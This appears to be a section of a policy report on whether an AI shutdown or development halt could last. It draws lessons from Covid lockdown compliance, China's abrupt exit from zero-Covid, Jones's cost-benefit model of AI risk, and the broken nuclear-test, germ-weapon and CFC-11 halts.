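According to early official estimates, GDP fell between the first and second quarters of 2020 by about 9% in the United States, 10% in Germany, 14% in France, 18% in Spain and 20% in Britain. Much of the output returned in the third quarter as governments loosened the rules, so none of these countries kept output that low for even six months. The milder restrictions that governments imposed and lifted until 2022 are better evidence of how long people will accept a loss.

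### Government orders and people's own caution

Much of the loss would have happened without any orders. Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson, economists at the University of Chicago, used phone data on visits to 2.25 million American businesses between 1 March and 16 May 2020. They compared similar businesses in the same commuting area, where one county had a stay-at-home order and another did not. Visits fell by more than 60 percentage points overall, and the orders explained only about 7 of those points. They concluded that lifting restrictions does little to restart growth while people still fear infection, according to NBER's *Consumers' Fear of Virus Outweighs Lockdown's Impact on Business*.

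The Becker Friedman Institute's *Drivers of Economic Decline* describes how they later extended the study to two more periods. In one, orders had an effect of 8.9%, close to the 7.7% they had estimated for the spring. In both, consumer activity fell further in counties where more people had died. The method may understate the effect of orders, since an order in one county can frighten people in the next, but the estimates would have to be far too low for orders to explain most of the fall.

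An AI shutdown could not rely on this kind of caution. Someone who avoids a crowded restaurant lowers her own risk, but a firm that stops using AI hardly lowers its own, because an AI catastrophe would also harm people who had never used it. The shutdown would therefore depend almost entirely on orders. Lifting those orders would also restore output fairly quickly, so anyone who wanted the output back would know to lobby for lifting them.

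### How compliance changed during 2020

*A worldwide assessment of changes in adherence to COVID-19 protective behaviours* (Petherick, Goldszmidt and colleagues, 2021) examines how closely people followed the rules between March and December 2020, before vaccination began. It uses 238,797 survey responses from Canada, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and ten European countries. It also uses Google's phone data from 124 countries on how long people stayed at home and how often they visited shops, restaurants and other leisure venues.

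The table shows changes relative to the first 30 days after each country's first compulsory measure. Petherick and colleagues adjusted for the strictness of the rules, so a decline means people were complying less than they had earlier under equally strict rules. The survey figures are points on a five-point scale, and the phone figures are percentage points.

| Behaviour | Source | After 150–180 days | In the last period measured |
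|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding gatherings | Survey | −0.68 | −0.54 |
| Avoiding going out | Survey | −0.54 | −0.46 |
| Wearing a mask | Survey | +0.73 | +0.99 |
| Time spent at home | Phones | −6.8 | −6.0 |
| Visits to shops and places of leisure | Phones | +19.3 | +15.6 |

People kept their distance less and less for about five months, then slightly more. By the low point, physical distancing had fallen by 15% in the surveys and by about 45% in the phone data. The two scales aren't directly comparable, and people may also have overstated their caution in the surveys. Even in the phone data, more than half of the initial change in behaviour remained.

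Mask wearing rose throughout. Petherick and colleagues suggest that people get used to a precaution that takes little effort, whereas staying away from friends gets harder the longer it lasts. An AI shutdown would probably impose both kinds of burden. A translator may soon get used to writing her own first drafts again, but a firm that loses customers every month to a competitor abroad will mind more as time passes.

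### The dispute over fatigue

The World Health Organization worried about "pandemic fatigue", a loss of motivation to comply. There is good evidence that the feeling exists. *Development and validation of the pandemic fatigue scale* used surveys of 34,582 people in Denmark and Germany, in which those who felt more fatigued also reported following the health advice less. In an experiment with another 1,584 people, lowering their motivation made them less willing to follow the advice.

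It is less clear that fatigue caused compliance to decline. *Understanding the dynamics and interplay of public support and adherence* followed 20,475 people in the Netherlands through six surveys between December 2020 and March 2022. Support for most measures rose and fell with the severity of the pandemic and the strictness of the rules, while compliance stayed mostly stable. If people had simply been growing tired of the measures, both should have declined steadily.

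Petherick and colleagues found that compliance fell more in rich countries than in poor ones, the opposite of what we would expect if people had stopped complying because they couldn't afford to stay at home. Visits to shops and places of leisure rose by 21.5 percentage points in high-income countries and 14.7 in low-income ones. Changing fear of the disease explains only part of this pattern. When the researchers adjusted for deaths, the weather and online searches about Covid, compliance still declined, but its later recovery was smaller. This suggests that people became more careful again partly because the danger had visibly grown.

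People object to long restrictions when asked about them in advance. *Understanding public support for COVID-19 pandemic mitigation measures over time* cites a German experiment in which acceptance fell mainly because of a lockdown's length, while the number of activities it covered made little difference. A Spanish survey also found that people were less willing to accept longer confinement. These answers were about hypothetical lockdowns, but they suggest a government might find a short, complete AI shutdown easier to defend than a long, partial one.

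### What helped people to keep complying

Compliance held up better in countries where people trusted one another. After 180 to 210 days, visits to shops and places of leisure had risen about 15 points further in countries where fewer people trust strangers. Part of this gap may arise because people in high-trust countries had changed their behaviour less to begin with, so visits had less room to rise again. Trust in institutions made no clear difference. Petherick and colleagues reason that people find staying at home worthwhile only if others do it too. A firm deciding whether to obey an AI shutdown would likewise have to consider whether its competitors would obey.

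Governments also replaced much of the lost income. Britain paid furloughed workers 80% of their wages, up to £2,500 a month. In the United States, households' total disposable income rose in the second quarter of 2020, even as output collapsed, because the government sent them so much money. Many people therefore didn't feel the loss of output as a loss of income. In a survey that Moran Bodas and Kobi Peleg ran in Israel early in the pandemic, 94% of respondents said they would quarantine themselves if the state covered their lost wages, but fewer than 57% said they would if it did not. A government could borrow to replace lost income for months, but probably not for a decade.

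An expected end date helps only if the government keeps to it. In March 2020 Guglielmo Briscese and three other economists asked Italians how they would react if the lockdown were extended. People were less willing to keep isolating if the extension was longer than they had expected. From late 2020 people could expect vaccines to end the restrictions. Nobody can give a similar date for making AI safe, so a government that announced a six-month shutdown might have to extend it several times, disappointing people each time.

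### Sweden's lighter restrictions

Sweden kept shops, restaurants and schools for younger pupils open in the spring of 2020. It banned gatherings of more than 50 people but relied mostly on advice.

Sweden gained little economically from avoiding a lockdown. Its GDP fell by about 8% in the second quarter of 2020, slightly more than in Denmark, Norway or Finland. Over the whole year it fell by between 2% and 3%, much like Denmark's and Finland's, while the euro area's fell by over 6%. Economists at the University of Copenhagen found that spending by one bank's customers in the first weeks of the pandemic fell by about 25% in Sweden and 29% in Denmark, which had locked down. Swedes had become cautious without being ordered to. By the end of 2020, Sweden's Covid death rate was about four times Denmark's and ten times Norway's, though later waves narrowed the gap.

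Opponents of lockdowns in other countries often pointed to Sweden. In September 2020 its state epidemiologist, Anders Tegnell, was among the scientists who spoke to the British prime minister, Boris Johnson. Johnson then rejected a short national lockdown that his official advisers had urged him to consider. Other scientists gave him similar advice, so we can't tell whether the Swedish example changed his mind. England locked down again on 5 November. Norway and Denmark didn't copy Sweden, and they kept most Swedes out when they reopened to each other's travellers in June 2020.

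Countries with stricter rules may also have influenced people in countries with looser ones. *Adherence to infection prevention measures and vaccine uptake among pregnant women* found that pregnant women and new mothers in Sweden wore masks more as the pandemic went on, though the authorities did not recommend it, and suggests that the women may have been following practice abroad. Sweden also tightened its own rules that winter.

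A country that kept its AI running through an international shutdown would be a more tempting example than Sweden was during Covid. Sweden soon suffered from the virus it chose not to suppress. An AI holdout might gain output and military power for years before anything went wrong, and if something did, the countries that had stopped might suffer just as much.

### The end of China's zero-Covid policy

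China kept trying to eliminate the virus for almost three years. It locked down cities where infections appeared, quarantined infected people and their contacts in special centres, and tested residents every few days. For the first two years, this spared most of the country both the disease and long restrictions. *China's Changing COVID-19 Policies* (Xu, 2023) notes that Chinese exports rose by 30% between 2020 and 2021, while the pandemic was disrupting production elsewhere. Most Chinese people therefore gave up far less than three years of normal life.

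That changed in 2022 with the Omicron variant, which spread too easily for the old methods to contain. Shanghai spent two months under lockdown that spring, and Tiezzi (2022), in *China’s Zero COVID Dilemma*, counted more than 80 cities with at least partial lockdowns between August and the end of the year. *The Economic Cost of Locking down like China* used truck traffic to estimate that a month's full lockdown reduced a city's real income by 54%. Locking down the four largest cities together would have reduced national GDP by 8.7%, presumably for that month.

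China's economy was 4.8% larger in the first quarter of 2022 than a year earlier, but barely grew in the second. *The Sudden End of Zero-Covid* (Pei, 2023) estimates that the policy added about $33 billion to public health spending that year. Another year of mass testing and quarantine centres would have cost over $100 billion. Local governments paid most of these bills, and their income from land sales had fallen by more than a quarter.

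China's zero-COVID policy ended within weeks. Most of the dates below come from Pei, and the details of the new rules come from *Swift and extensive Omicron outbreak in China after sudden exit from ‘zero-COVID’*.

| Date in 2022 | Event |
|---|---|
| 16–22 October | A Communist Party congress gives Xi Jinping a third term as leader |
| 10–11 November | The leadership approves 20 measures that relax some of the rules |
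| 22 November | The government's pandemic task force says the policy will not change |
| 26–28 November | Protests break out in major cities |
| 30 November | The deputy prime minister in charge of the task force hints at a change of policy |
| 7 December | The government drops nearly all restrictions |

The protests followed an apartment fire in Urumqi that killed ten people. Many people blamed the lockdown for trapping the residents. Asia Times' *How China fell into its zero-Covid trap* (2022) reported tens of thousands of protesters, some of them on about 75 university campuses. Smaller cities had already seen hundreds of protests since June, according to Asia Society's *One Year on From “White Paper” Protests, Disillusionment With China’s Government Persists*.

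Observers disagree about how much the protests mattered. Deng Yuwen, a former editor at a Party newspaper, told the South China Morning Post in *How political and economic pressure led to Beijing’s abrupt U-turn on zero-Covid* that they had been a major factor in speeding up the change. Pei ranks the economic cost and the failure to contain Omicron first, and thinks the protests turned a gradual exit into a sudden one. Once the congress was over, Xi also lost a political reason to keep the restrictions, which was to avoid an embarrassing outbreak beforehand.

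Xu finds both explanations too simple. He calls the protests small and scattered, and points out that China had prospered under the policy for two years and rarely abandons other policies that hurt the economy. He argues that the groups that had supported the restrictions gave up on them one after another. Officials and business owners went first, and workers' strikes and urban protests then added to the pressure. He thinks the leaders had probably agreed to end the policy well before the congress and were waiting until it was over.

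If so, they made very few preparations. A student protester quoted in Semafor's *One year since China zero-COVID protests* took the shortage of basic fever medicine as evidence that no change had been planned until November. Pei's explanation is that local officials were afraid to stock up because preparing for an exit would have looked disloyal. The shortage is therefore weak evidence against Xu.

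The dates fit Pei's account best. The leadership had begun to relax the rules two weeks before the big protests, so the protests can't have started the process. But on 27 November a commentary in the Party's newspaper, *People's Daily*, promised to maintain zero-Covid "unswervingly", and the next day a commentary under the same pen name didn't mention the policy. Pei infers that Xi decided to end the policy at an unannounced meeting on the 27th. The government has never confirmed this.

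An AI shutdown could fail in the same way if dangerous systems kept running in other countries or in hidden data centres. People would still lose output but get little protection. China was also almost alone in pursuing elimination by then, since Australia and New Zealand had given it up in 2021 and Taiwan in May 2022. Chinese citizens could compare their lives with those of people abroad.

The sudden exit also did harm. By late January about 80% of the population had caught the virus, according to the chief epidemiologist at China's disease control centre. Officials reported nearly 60,000 deaths in hospitals, while estimates of total deaths from academic models ranged from 1 million to 1.5 million in two months. The government had earlier claimed that the policy had saved 1 million lives, according to Fortune's *What is China’s Covid Zero policy?* (2022). Vaccines and a milder variant meant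 that fewer people died than would have in 2020, but the policy had only delayed some deaths. A government that discouraged any talk of restarting AI, to make its shutdown look permanent, could likewise end up restarting in a hurry, before the safety work was done.

### What people should accept, and what they do

According to Project Syndicate's *The Zero-COVID Revolution?*, Columbia University economist Shang-Jin Wei estimated that China's containment policies cost $384 billion in lost GDP and saved lives worth up to $1 trillion. By those figures the restrictions were worth their cost, but the public still turned against them.

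The economist Charles Jones has made a similar calculation for AI. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, starts from the roughly $10 million that American government agencies are willing to spend to save one life. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head. The share of GDP worth spending on safety, m, then satisfies

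m/(1 − m) = e × d × v

where d is the risk of extinction, v is the value of a person's remaining life in years of average consumption, and e is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. With d at 1%, v at 180 and e at a cautious 0.01, m is about 1.8%.

In his fuller model, Jones assumes that the danger comes in ten years, that the risk is 1%, and that spending can remove at most half of it. Spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of the risk. The best level of spending is then 15.8% of GDP every year. Across 10 million runs with different assumptions, the best level averaged 8.1%. It was zero in a third of the runs, because the risk was very small or spending hardly reduced it. Jones places no value on future generations in these calculations. Counting one future generation the same size as today's population raises the 15.8% to 29.5%.

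Jones compares this with Covid, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP over a disease that killed about 0.3% of those at risk. Many experts think the danger from AI is at least that large. Jones doesn't claim that 4% was the right amount, and he accepts that the pandemic was short. In an article for Stanford, Gilson (2026) attributes the 4% loss to lockdowns and other health measures. In his paper, Jones attributes it to individuals cutting back, which fits Goolsbee and Syverson's findings better.

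Jones asks how much to spend on making AI safer, assuming that development continues, but we can also use his values to judge a shutdown. By his figures, eliminating a 1% risk that lies ten years ahead is worth about 1.2 years of GDP. If a shutdown cost 10% of output a year, as in the earlier example of an economy with a 5% AI share, it would be worth keeping for roughly a decade, provided it removed the risk permanently.

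A shutdown that only delayed the danger would be worth much less than one that reduced it. A life valued at $10 million with 40 years left is worth $250,000 a year, so delaying a 1% risk by one year is worth $2,500 to each person. That is about 4.5% of average American consumption, less than half of what the shutdown would cost. At a 5% risk, a year's delay would be worth about 22% of consumption, enough to justify the shutdown. Jones cites a survey of AI researchers in which the median estimate of the risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. People who disagree about a long shutdown may therefore disagree mostly about how large the danger is and whether anyone would use the time to reduce it.

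These are calculations of what people should accept if they valued their lives as government agencies do. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, also argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies spending much more on preventing catastrophes. They add that a democratic government can't use the interests of distant future generations to justify extreme costs to people alive now. Voters may not accept even a cost that passes the cost-benefit test, particularly if they doubt the estimate of the risk.

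During the pandemic, people could see deaths rising in their own area instead of relying on an estimate, and many became more careful when that happened. With the AI systems off, there might be no visible sign of danger, and a shutdown that had prevented a catastrophe would look the same as one that had been unnecessary. Researchers could keep testing dangerous models in isolation and publish what they found, but the public would have to trust those findings while bearing the economic cost every month.

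## Three international halts that were broken: nuclear tests, germ weapons and CFC-11

Even if voters put up with an AI shutdown for years, a foreign government could end it by breaking the agreement. The Soviet Union broke a halt in nuclear testing in 1961. It also ran a secret germ weapons programme for almost two decades under a treaty banning them. From about 2013, factories in eastern China made CFC-11, a gas that countries had agreed to stop producing because it destroys the ozone layer. All three halts stopped people from making or improving something, so they are closer to a halt in AI development than to an AI shutdown. The temptation to break them came from armies, weapons laboratories and manufacturers.

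### How three countries stopped testing without a treaty

Between 1953 and 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain exploded 231 nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, according to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003). Radioactive fallout frightened people around the world, particularly after an American test in 1954 contaminated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. President Dwight Eisenhower wanted to stop testing, partly to improve America's image, but the head of his Atomic Energy Commission and senior Pentagon officials wanted to continue so that the United States would stay ahead.

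In March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it was halting its nuclear tests, which put pressure on the United States to follow. Scientists from both sides met in Geneva that summer to work out whether they could detect a secret test. They concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect atmospheric explosions as small as one kiloton (the force of 1,000 tonnes of TNT) and 90% of underground explosions down to five kilotons. The day after they finished, Eisenhower offered to stop American tests for a year if the Soviet Union and Britain did the same. The year would start on 31 October, when talks on a permanent ban would begin.

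All three countries hurried to test before the deadline, and the Soviet Union kept testing until three days after it. Eisenhower (1958) said in his *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* that the late Soviet tests released the United States from its offer to suspend testing, but that it would continue the suspension "for the time being".

The halt in nuclear testing rested on government statements that grew weaker over time. In August 1959 the Soviet government promised not to resume testing unless the Western powers did, according to the New Zealand Press Association's *Atom Tests*. The Soviet government did not say whether a first test by France, which had no nuclear weapons yet, would count. Later that year, Eisenhower (1959) said in *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium* that the United States would be free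 to resume testing from the end of the year. He promised only to announce any resumption in advance, and said that weapons research and laboratory experiments would continue.

The talks stalled over inspection. Instruments could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted to send teams to the site of suspicious tremors. In the early 1960s they usually proposed 20 visits a year. They later treated eight to ten as enough to deter cheating, and President John F. Kennedy was prepared to consider five. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would accept two or three at most. He wrote in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". A country that is behind in AI might refuse inspectors for the same reason, even if it had no plan to cheat.

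The two sides came close to a partial agreement in the spring of 1960, but on 1 May the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane, ending the chance of settling the remaining points at that month's Paris summit. The halt continued without a treaty or inspectors. Ordinary Americans lost nothing by it, but the Pentagon constantly pressed for new tests. In Britain, according to Moore's *The British Government, Nuclear Testing, and the Arms Race, 1961–1962*, neither the military nor the atomic scientists lobbied hard for tests, even after the Soviet Union had resumed.

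### France keeps testing

France, which had stayed out of the halt from the start, exploded its first nuclear weapon in the Sahara in February 1960. It finished its first series of atmospheric tests on 25 April 1961. According to NZPA-Reuter's *Test Ban Talks*, the Soviet delegate in Geneva threatened three weeks later that the Soviet Union would walk out of the talks and resume testing if France or any other Western power tested again. He said the United States and Britain encouraged the French and benefited from their results. The American and British delegates denied helping France or receiving its data.

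### Why the Soviet Union resumed

The Soviet Union announced on 30 August 1961 that it would resume nuclear testing. American intelligence had found out shortly beforehand, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*, so the White House could reply within about two hours, but American laboratories took much longer to respond.

| Date | Soviet Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| July 1961 | Khrushchev tells a Kremlin meeting that tests will resume | Scientists advise Kennedy that no test is urgent |
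| 1 September | First test | |
| 5 September | | Kennedy orders underground tests |
| Mid-September | | First underground test |
| Early November | Series ends, after 45 explosions in 65 days | Kennedy announces preparations for atmospheric tests |
| Spring 1962 | | Atmospheric tests begin |

Military need is the simplest explanation for the Soviet decision to resume testing. In the State Department's *Report of the Ad Hoc Panel on Nuclear Testing*, scientists under the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky told Kennedy that the United States would keep some technological lead for some time if neither country tested. They also thought the state of Soviet weapons technology gave Moscow a strong incentive to test. A freeze favours the side that is ahead when it begins. Khrushchev complained that his country had carried out less than a third as many tests as Britain, America and France together. The country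 that is behind in an AI halt would have the same grievance and might be more likely to defect.

Berlin was the second motive. Khrushchev wanted to sign a peace treaty with East Germany that would change the legal basis of Western access to West Berlin, and the West had responded with military preparations. In the State Department's *Special National Intelligence Estimate, SNIE 11–11–61* (1961), written a week after the announcement, American intelligence analysts thought that Soviet military leaders had been asking for tests with growing urgency, above all to develop missile defences. In their view, Berlin was the political reason for going ahead that summer, after milder shows of strength had failed to move the West.

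Khrushchev's explanation for resuming nuclear tests shifted from one day to the next. In September 1961 the Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, came to Moscow to appeal for peace. On 6 September, Khrushchev told him that Western threats over Germany had left no choice, and complained in passing that nobody asked France to stop testing (Wilson Center Digital Archive, *Record of the Conversation of the Chairman of the Council of Ministers*, 1961). The next day he put much more emphasis on the French tests, saying that world opinion had stayed calm while France tested and that other countries would follow its example (Wilson Center Digital Archive, *Memorandum of Conversation of N.S. Khrushchev with the Prime Minister of India*, 1961). He also called the American inspection plan espionage.

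Khrushchev had hoped that the Americans would resume testing first. On 26 July 1961 he told Kennedy's disarmament adviser, John McCloy, that Soviet scientists wanted tests for a 100-megaton bomb. He had told them the Americans might begin "and thereby help us", according to the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Record of a Conversation Between N. S. Khrushchev with J. McCloy* (1961). By then he had probably made up his mind, since Andrei Sakharov's memoirs date the Kremlin meeting at which Khrushchev announced the decision to 10 July. According to the American Institute of Physics' *Nuclear Testing & Conscience*, Sakharov, a leading designer of the Soviet hydrogen bomb, was the only one at the meeting to object openly. He argued that new tests would yield little technically and would damage international security.

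The military and Berlin explanations are compatible. The Soviet Union had been preparing its test sites for many months, so it was considering new tests before the Berlin crisis peaked, and the crisis helps explain why it resumed testing in September. The preparations alone don't prove that it always meant to break the halt, because a government that expected its rival to resume would also have prepared. Eisenhower had said publicly that the United States was free to resume testing.

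The French tests look more like an excuse for the Soviet Union to resume testing than the reason it did. The halt had already lasted a year and a half despite them, and France carried out no test between the Soviet threat in May and the announcement in August, as the American negotiator pointed out in Geneva. The excuse did not work very well. Time quoted a Nigerian trade union leader who recalled Soviet support for the African campaign against the Sahara tests and asked how Moscow could resume its own. Still, France was far behind both superpowers, and a holdout close to the leaders in AI would be much harder to ignore.

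### What the prepared side gained

Kennedy described the Soviet gains in a televised speech, *Nuclear Testing and Disarmament* (White House, 1962). More than half of the Soviet tests were used to develop new weapons. Fourteen had yields of one megaton or more, bringing the Soviet total in that range to 30, compared with 20 American tests before the halt. Kennedy put the largest explosion at 58 megatons, but the Soviet figure of about 50 is now generally used.

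Kennedy said all this had not made the Soviet Union superior, but it had given Soviet laboratories a mass of data to work on for two or three years. He feared what another series of tests might do if the United States stood still. He had a reason to stress the danger, since he was announcing American atmospheric tests in the same speech. In January, a group of weapons scientists under the physicist Hans Bethe had reached a similar judgement, in drier terms, in the State Department's *Report of Foreign Weapons Evaluation Group*. They found the Soviet technology highly sophisticated, and at least two explosions showed "modest but significant improvements". But some explosions had only checked designs from 1958, and the Soviet Union would need more tests to match American warheads in the lightest class.

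The Soviet Union gained a head start of nearly eight months in atmospheric testing and a good deal of knowledge. Kennedy attributed the American delay partly to the nature of research. Top scientists would not keep concentrating on an experiment that might never take place, he said, and large laboratories could not stand by waiting for another country to break its word. During the halt, American designers had concentrated on weapons they could rely on without testing, while Soviet designers, according to one American assessment, had worked from the beginning on ideas that would need atmospheric tests.

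Secret testing might have helped the Soviet Union more, but only slowly. The Panofsky panel did not know whether the Soviets had tested underground during the halt, and admitted that they could have done so without leaving evidence. It estimated that extensive secret testing could give the Soviet Union the lead in as little as three to four years if the United States did not test. So the United States had a few years to notice and respond. Gan's model of an AI pause, discussed further in a later section, depends heavily on how long the equivalent period would be for AI.

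The breach did more lasting damage to the idea of an informal halt. On 3 September, Kennedy and Britain had offered to ban all tests that produced fallout. In *Statement by the President on Ordering Resumption of Underground Nuclear Tests* (1961), Kennedy ordered new tests but kept the offer open until 9 September, when Khrushchev rejected it. In his 1962 speech Kennedy promised "never to offer again an uninspected moratorium". Some officials went further. William Foster, who ran the US arms control agency, said at a meeting recorded in *Foreign Relations, 1961-1963, Arms Control and Disarmament* that limits on testing might no longer be in America's interest, although he worried about the consequences of changing course.

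*Working with the Adversary* (2023), a study by the American research organisation CNA, classes the moratorium as a partial success that then failed. That seems fair. The moratorium kept three rivals from openly testing for 34 months, but the two superpowers then made up for much of the lost time by testing more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962.

### The treaty of 1963

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 made the United States and the Soviet Union more eager for an agreement, but they still could not agree on the number of inspections. In January 1963 Kennedy postponed some tests during the talks. In *Statement by the President on Postponing Underground Testing in Nevada* (Kennedy, 1963), he repeated that he would not accept another indefinite moratorium and said that this time the United States was staying ready to test at any moment. Staying ready was easier than in 1961 because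 American laboratories had recently been testing and Kennedy was postponing only some explosions.

The negotiators gave up on banning underground tests. The Limited Test Ban Treaty, which the United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom signed on 5 August 1963, prohibits nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in outer space. Each side could watch for violations from outside the other's territory, so the treaty needed no inspectors. None of the three countries has openly tested in the atmosphere since.

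The test ban treaty lasted partly because it restricted its parties so little. The Panofsky panel had already advised that confining tests to underground sites would not seriously narrow the range of weapons the Americans could develop, though some tests would be harder and more expensive. Burr and Montford call the treaty a significant success for public health but say it failed to stop the arms race, since underground tests became routine. Governments might likewise keep to an AI treaty for decades without becoming much safer, if it banned only the largest training runs and companies found another route to the same abilities.

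France and China refused to sign the 1963 test ban treaty, and both tested in the atmosphere for years afterwards. Kennedy had wanted a treaty partly to isolate China, which had not yet tested a bomb. His officials considered joint military action with the Soviet Union against the Chinese programme, and the American negotiator in Moscow sounded out Khrushchev, who was not interested. The superpowers therefore accepted the two holdouts, which they could tolerate because both were so far behind them in nuclear weapons.

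### Germ weapons under a treaty with no inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of germ weapons, but it created no inspection system. A government that suspected another of cheating could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The United States had renounced germ weapons in 1969, partly because it had nuclear weapons to deter an attack.

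The Soviet Union helped write the Biological Weapons Convention and then enlarged its own germ weapons programme. In 1973–74 it set up Biopreparat, officially to make vaccines and medicines. Biopreparat did make some, but it also worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox as weapons and tried to make bacteria resistant to antibiotics. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat who moved to the United States in 1992, said that the whole programme had employed about 60,000 people at its peak. Its size did not reveal its purpose, because a plant can use the same tanks to grow bacteria for vaccines and for weapons.

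In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States questioned this in 1980 but had no right to inspect the site, and some Western scientists, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, found the official story plausible. Meselson and his colleagues disproved it only after they were able to work in the city. *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (1994) showed that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip south of the plant, and that livestock had died farther out along the same line. The strip matched the direction of the wind shortly before the outbreak.

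The programme continued after the fatal accident at Sverdlovsk, and the Soviet Union moved large-scale anthrax production to Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan. Western governments learned how big Biopreparat was from Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, who defected to Britain in 1989. They privately pressed the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, about it. In 1992 the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that the programme had existed and that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak. He ordered the work to stop. Russia agreed to let American and British experts visit its sites, but they never got into the military laboratories.

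The Soviet Union spent a great deal of money on its secret germ weapons program, which killed some of its own citizens, and it is hard to say what the country gained. For years it had weapons that the United States had given up, and unmatched expertise in growing and spreading dangerous microbes. But it had no obvious way to use this advantage. It never used the weapons in a war, they couldn't deter an enemy that didn't know about them, and it already had thousands of nuclear warheads.

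Suspicion of the Americans may have kept the Soviet germ weapons programme going. Alibek wrote that he had believed the Americans were cheating too, until he toured their former weapons sites in December 1991 and found nothing. Inspections might have exposed the Soviet programme, but they might also have reassured its scientists that the Americans were complying.

### Tracing CFC-11 through the air

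Manufacturers once used CFC-11 to make insulating foam. Under the Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty, countries agreed to phase out its production, and developing countries had until 2010 to stop. Richer countries paid into a fund that helped poorer ones switch to other chemicals.

In *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (2018), Stephen Montzka, of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, and his colleagues reported that the concentration of the gas at remote measuring stations had fallen steadily from 2002 to 2012 and then fell only about half as fast. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had grown by 50%, which suggested a source in the north. They estimated that emissions had risen by 13,000 tonnes a year, give or take 5,000, or about 25%. Changes in the upper atmosphere might explain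 up to half of the increase. Countries had reported almost no production since 2006, and leaks from old foam did not seem able to account for the rest.

The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, contacted Chinese foam companies that summer, and 18 of them in ten provinces confirmed that they used CFC-11, which was cheaper than the legal alternatives.

Matthew Rigby and colleagues then located much of the source, in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (2019). Stations on the South Korean island of Jeju and the Japanese island of Hateruma measure the gas many times a day, and its concentration jumps when the wind has passed over a source. The team used weather models to work out where the air had been. Emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, mostly around the provinces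 of Shandong and Hebei, which accounted for at least 40% to 60% of the global increase. The team could not locate the rest, because few stations measure the air near other likely sources.

China's environment ministry inspected more than 1,000 companies and reported only a handful of offenders, which is hard to reconcile with CFC-11 emissions of thousands of tonnes a year. The ministry kept looking, and in 2020 a court in Zhejiang province sentenced a factory owner to ten months in prison for using about 850 tonnes of the gas.

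Global CFC-11 emissions fell quickly. Montzka and his colleagues found in 2021 that they had dropped by 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, to 52,000 tonnes, roughly their level before the increase. In a companion study, Sunyoung Park and colleagues estimated eastern China's emissions at 5,000 tonnes in 2019, about 10,000 tonnes a year less than in 2014–2017. They also found that emissions of two chemicals associated with making CFC-11 had begun to fall one or two years earlier. Some factories may therefore have cut production before the scandal broke, so we can't credit the whole drop to exposure and enforcement. The illegal production left between 90,000 and 725,000 extra tonnes of CFC-11 in foam and other products, and it will leak out over many years.

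The CFC-11 violators were companies, and their government had little to gain from their savings, so it could enforce the treaty without giving up anything it valued. A government that found a firm secretly training a powerful AI model might prefer to protect the firm or take over the model.

### How an AI halt compares

| | Nuclear tests | Germ weapons | CFC-11 | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could others see the breach? | At once in the atmosphere; not always underground | Suspicion after 4 years, a defector's account after 14 | After about 5 years | They could see a large data centre, but not what it was computing |
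| How fast could others answer? | About two weeks underground, nearly eight months in the atmosphere | Only after the defector came forward | Emissions fell within about a year of the first report | Perhaps weeks to restart, longer to catch up |
| What did the breaker gain? | Useful data, but not superiority | Weapons it had little use for | Lower costs | Possibly a large lead |
| Was there a cheap substitute? | Underground tests, after 1963 | Nuclear weapons | Other foaming chemicals | Existing models in a development halt; hardly any in a shutdown |

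Of the three halts, the germ weapons ban is the closest to an AI development halt in how easily outsiders could detect cheating. A large data centre is hard to hide, but outsiders can't tell whether it is serving customers or training a forbidden model, just as they couldn't tell what was growing in Biopreparat's tanks. Training a model releases nothing like fallout or CFC-11 that other countries could measure from a distance. A complete shutdown would make cheating at the big sites easier to spot, because a data centre that should be idle would be drawing a lot of power. It would make smaller models on ordinary computers only a little easier to detect. The treaty drafts propose inspections to fill these gaps.

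States that had kept to a development halt could probably restart faster than Kennedy's laboratories did, because their engineers and chips would have stayed busy with existing models. After a shutdown of several years, however, many of the engineers would have found other work. These states could also have less time to respond than the United States had in 1961, when American analysts thought it very unlikely that the new Soviet tests could produce usable weapons within the next few months. An AI model doesn't need a missile to carry it or a factory to produce it in quantity. Its owner could put it to work within days of finishing the training, when the other side might still be rehiring engineers.

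AI could differ most from the older cases in how much a state gains by cheating. A secret model could find flaws in a rival's software, design weapons or help to build its own successor, all without outsiders knowing that it existed. Nobody can say how large a lead this would give, but fear of it might be enough to end a halt. In July 1961 Kennedy's advisers saw no urgent need for nuclear tests, but by March 1962 he was telling Americans that their security depended on testing.

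Substitutes made it easy to comply with the 1963 treaty and the CFC-11 ban, but foam makers still cheated for a modest saving because for years nobody seemed to be checking. In a halt on AI development, existing models would be the legal substitute, and mostly a few companies and military agencies would be tempted to go further. A shutdown would ban existing models too, so any firm or ministry with a copy could save itself work by secretly running it.

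## If the United States stopped and China did not

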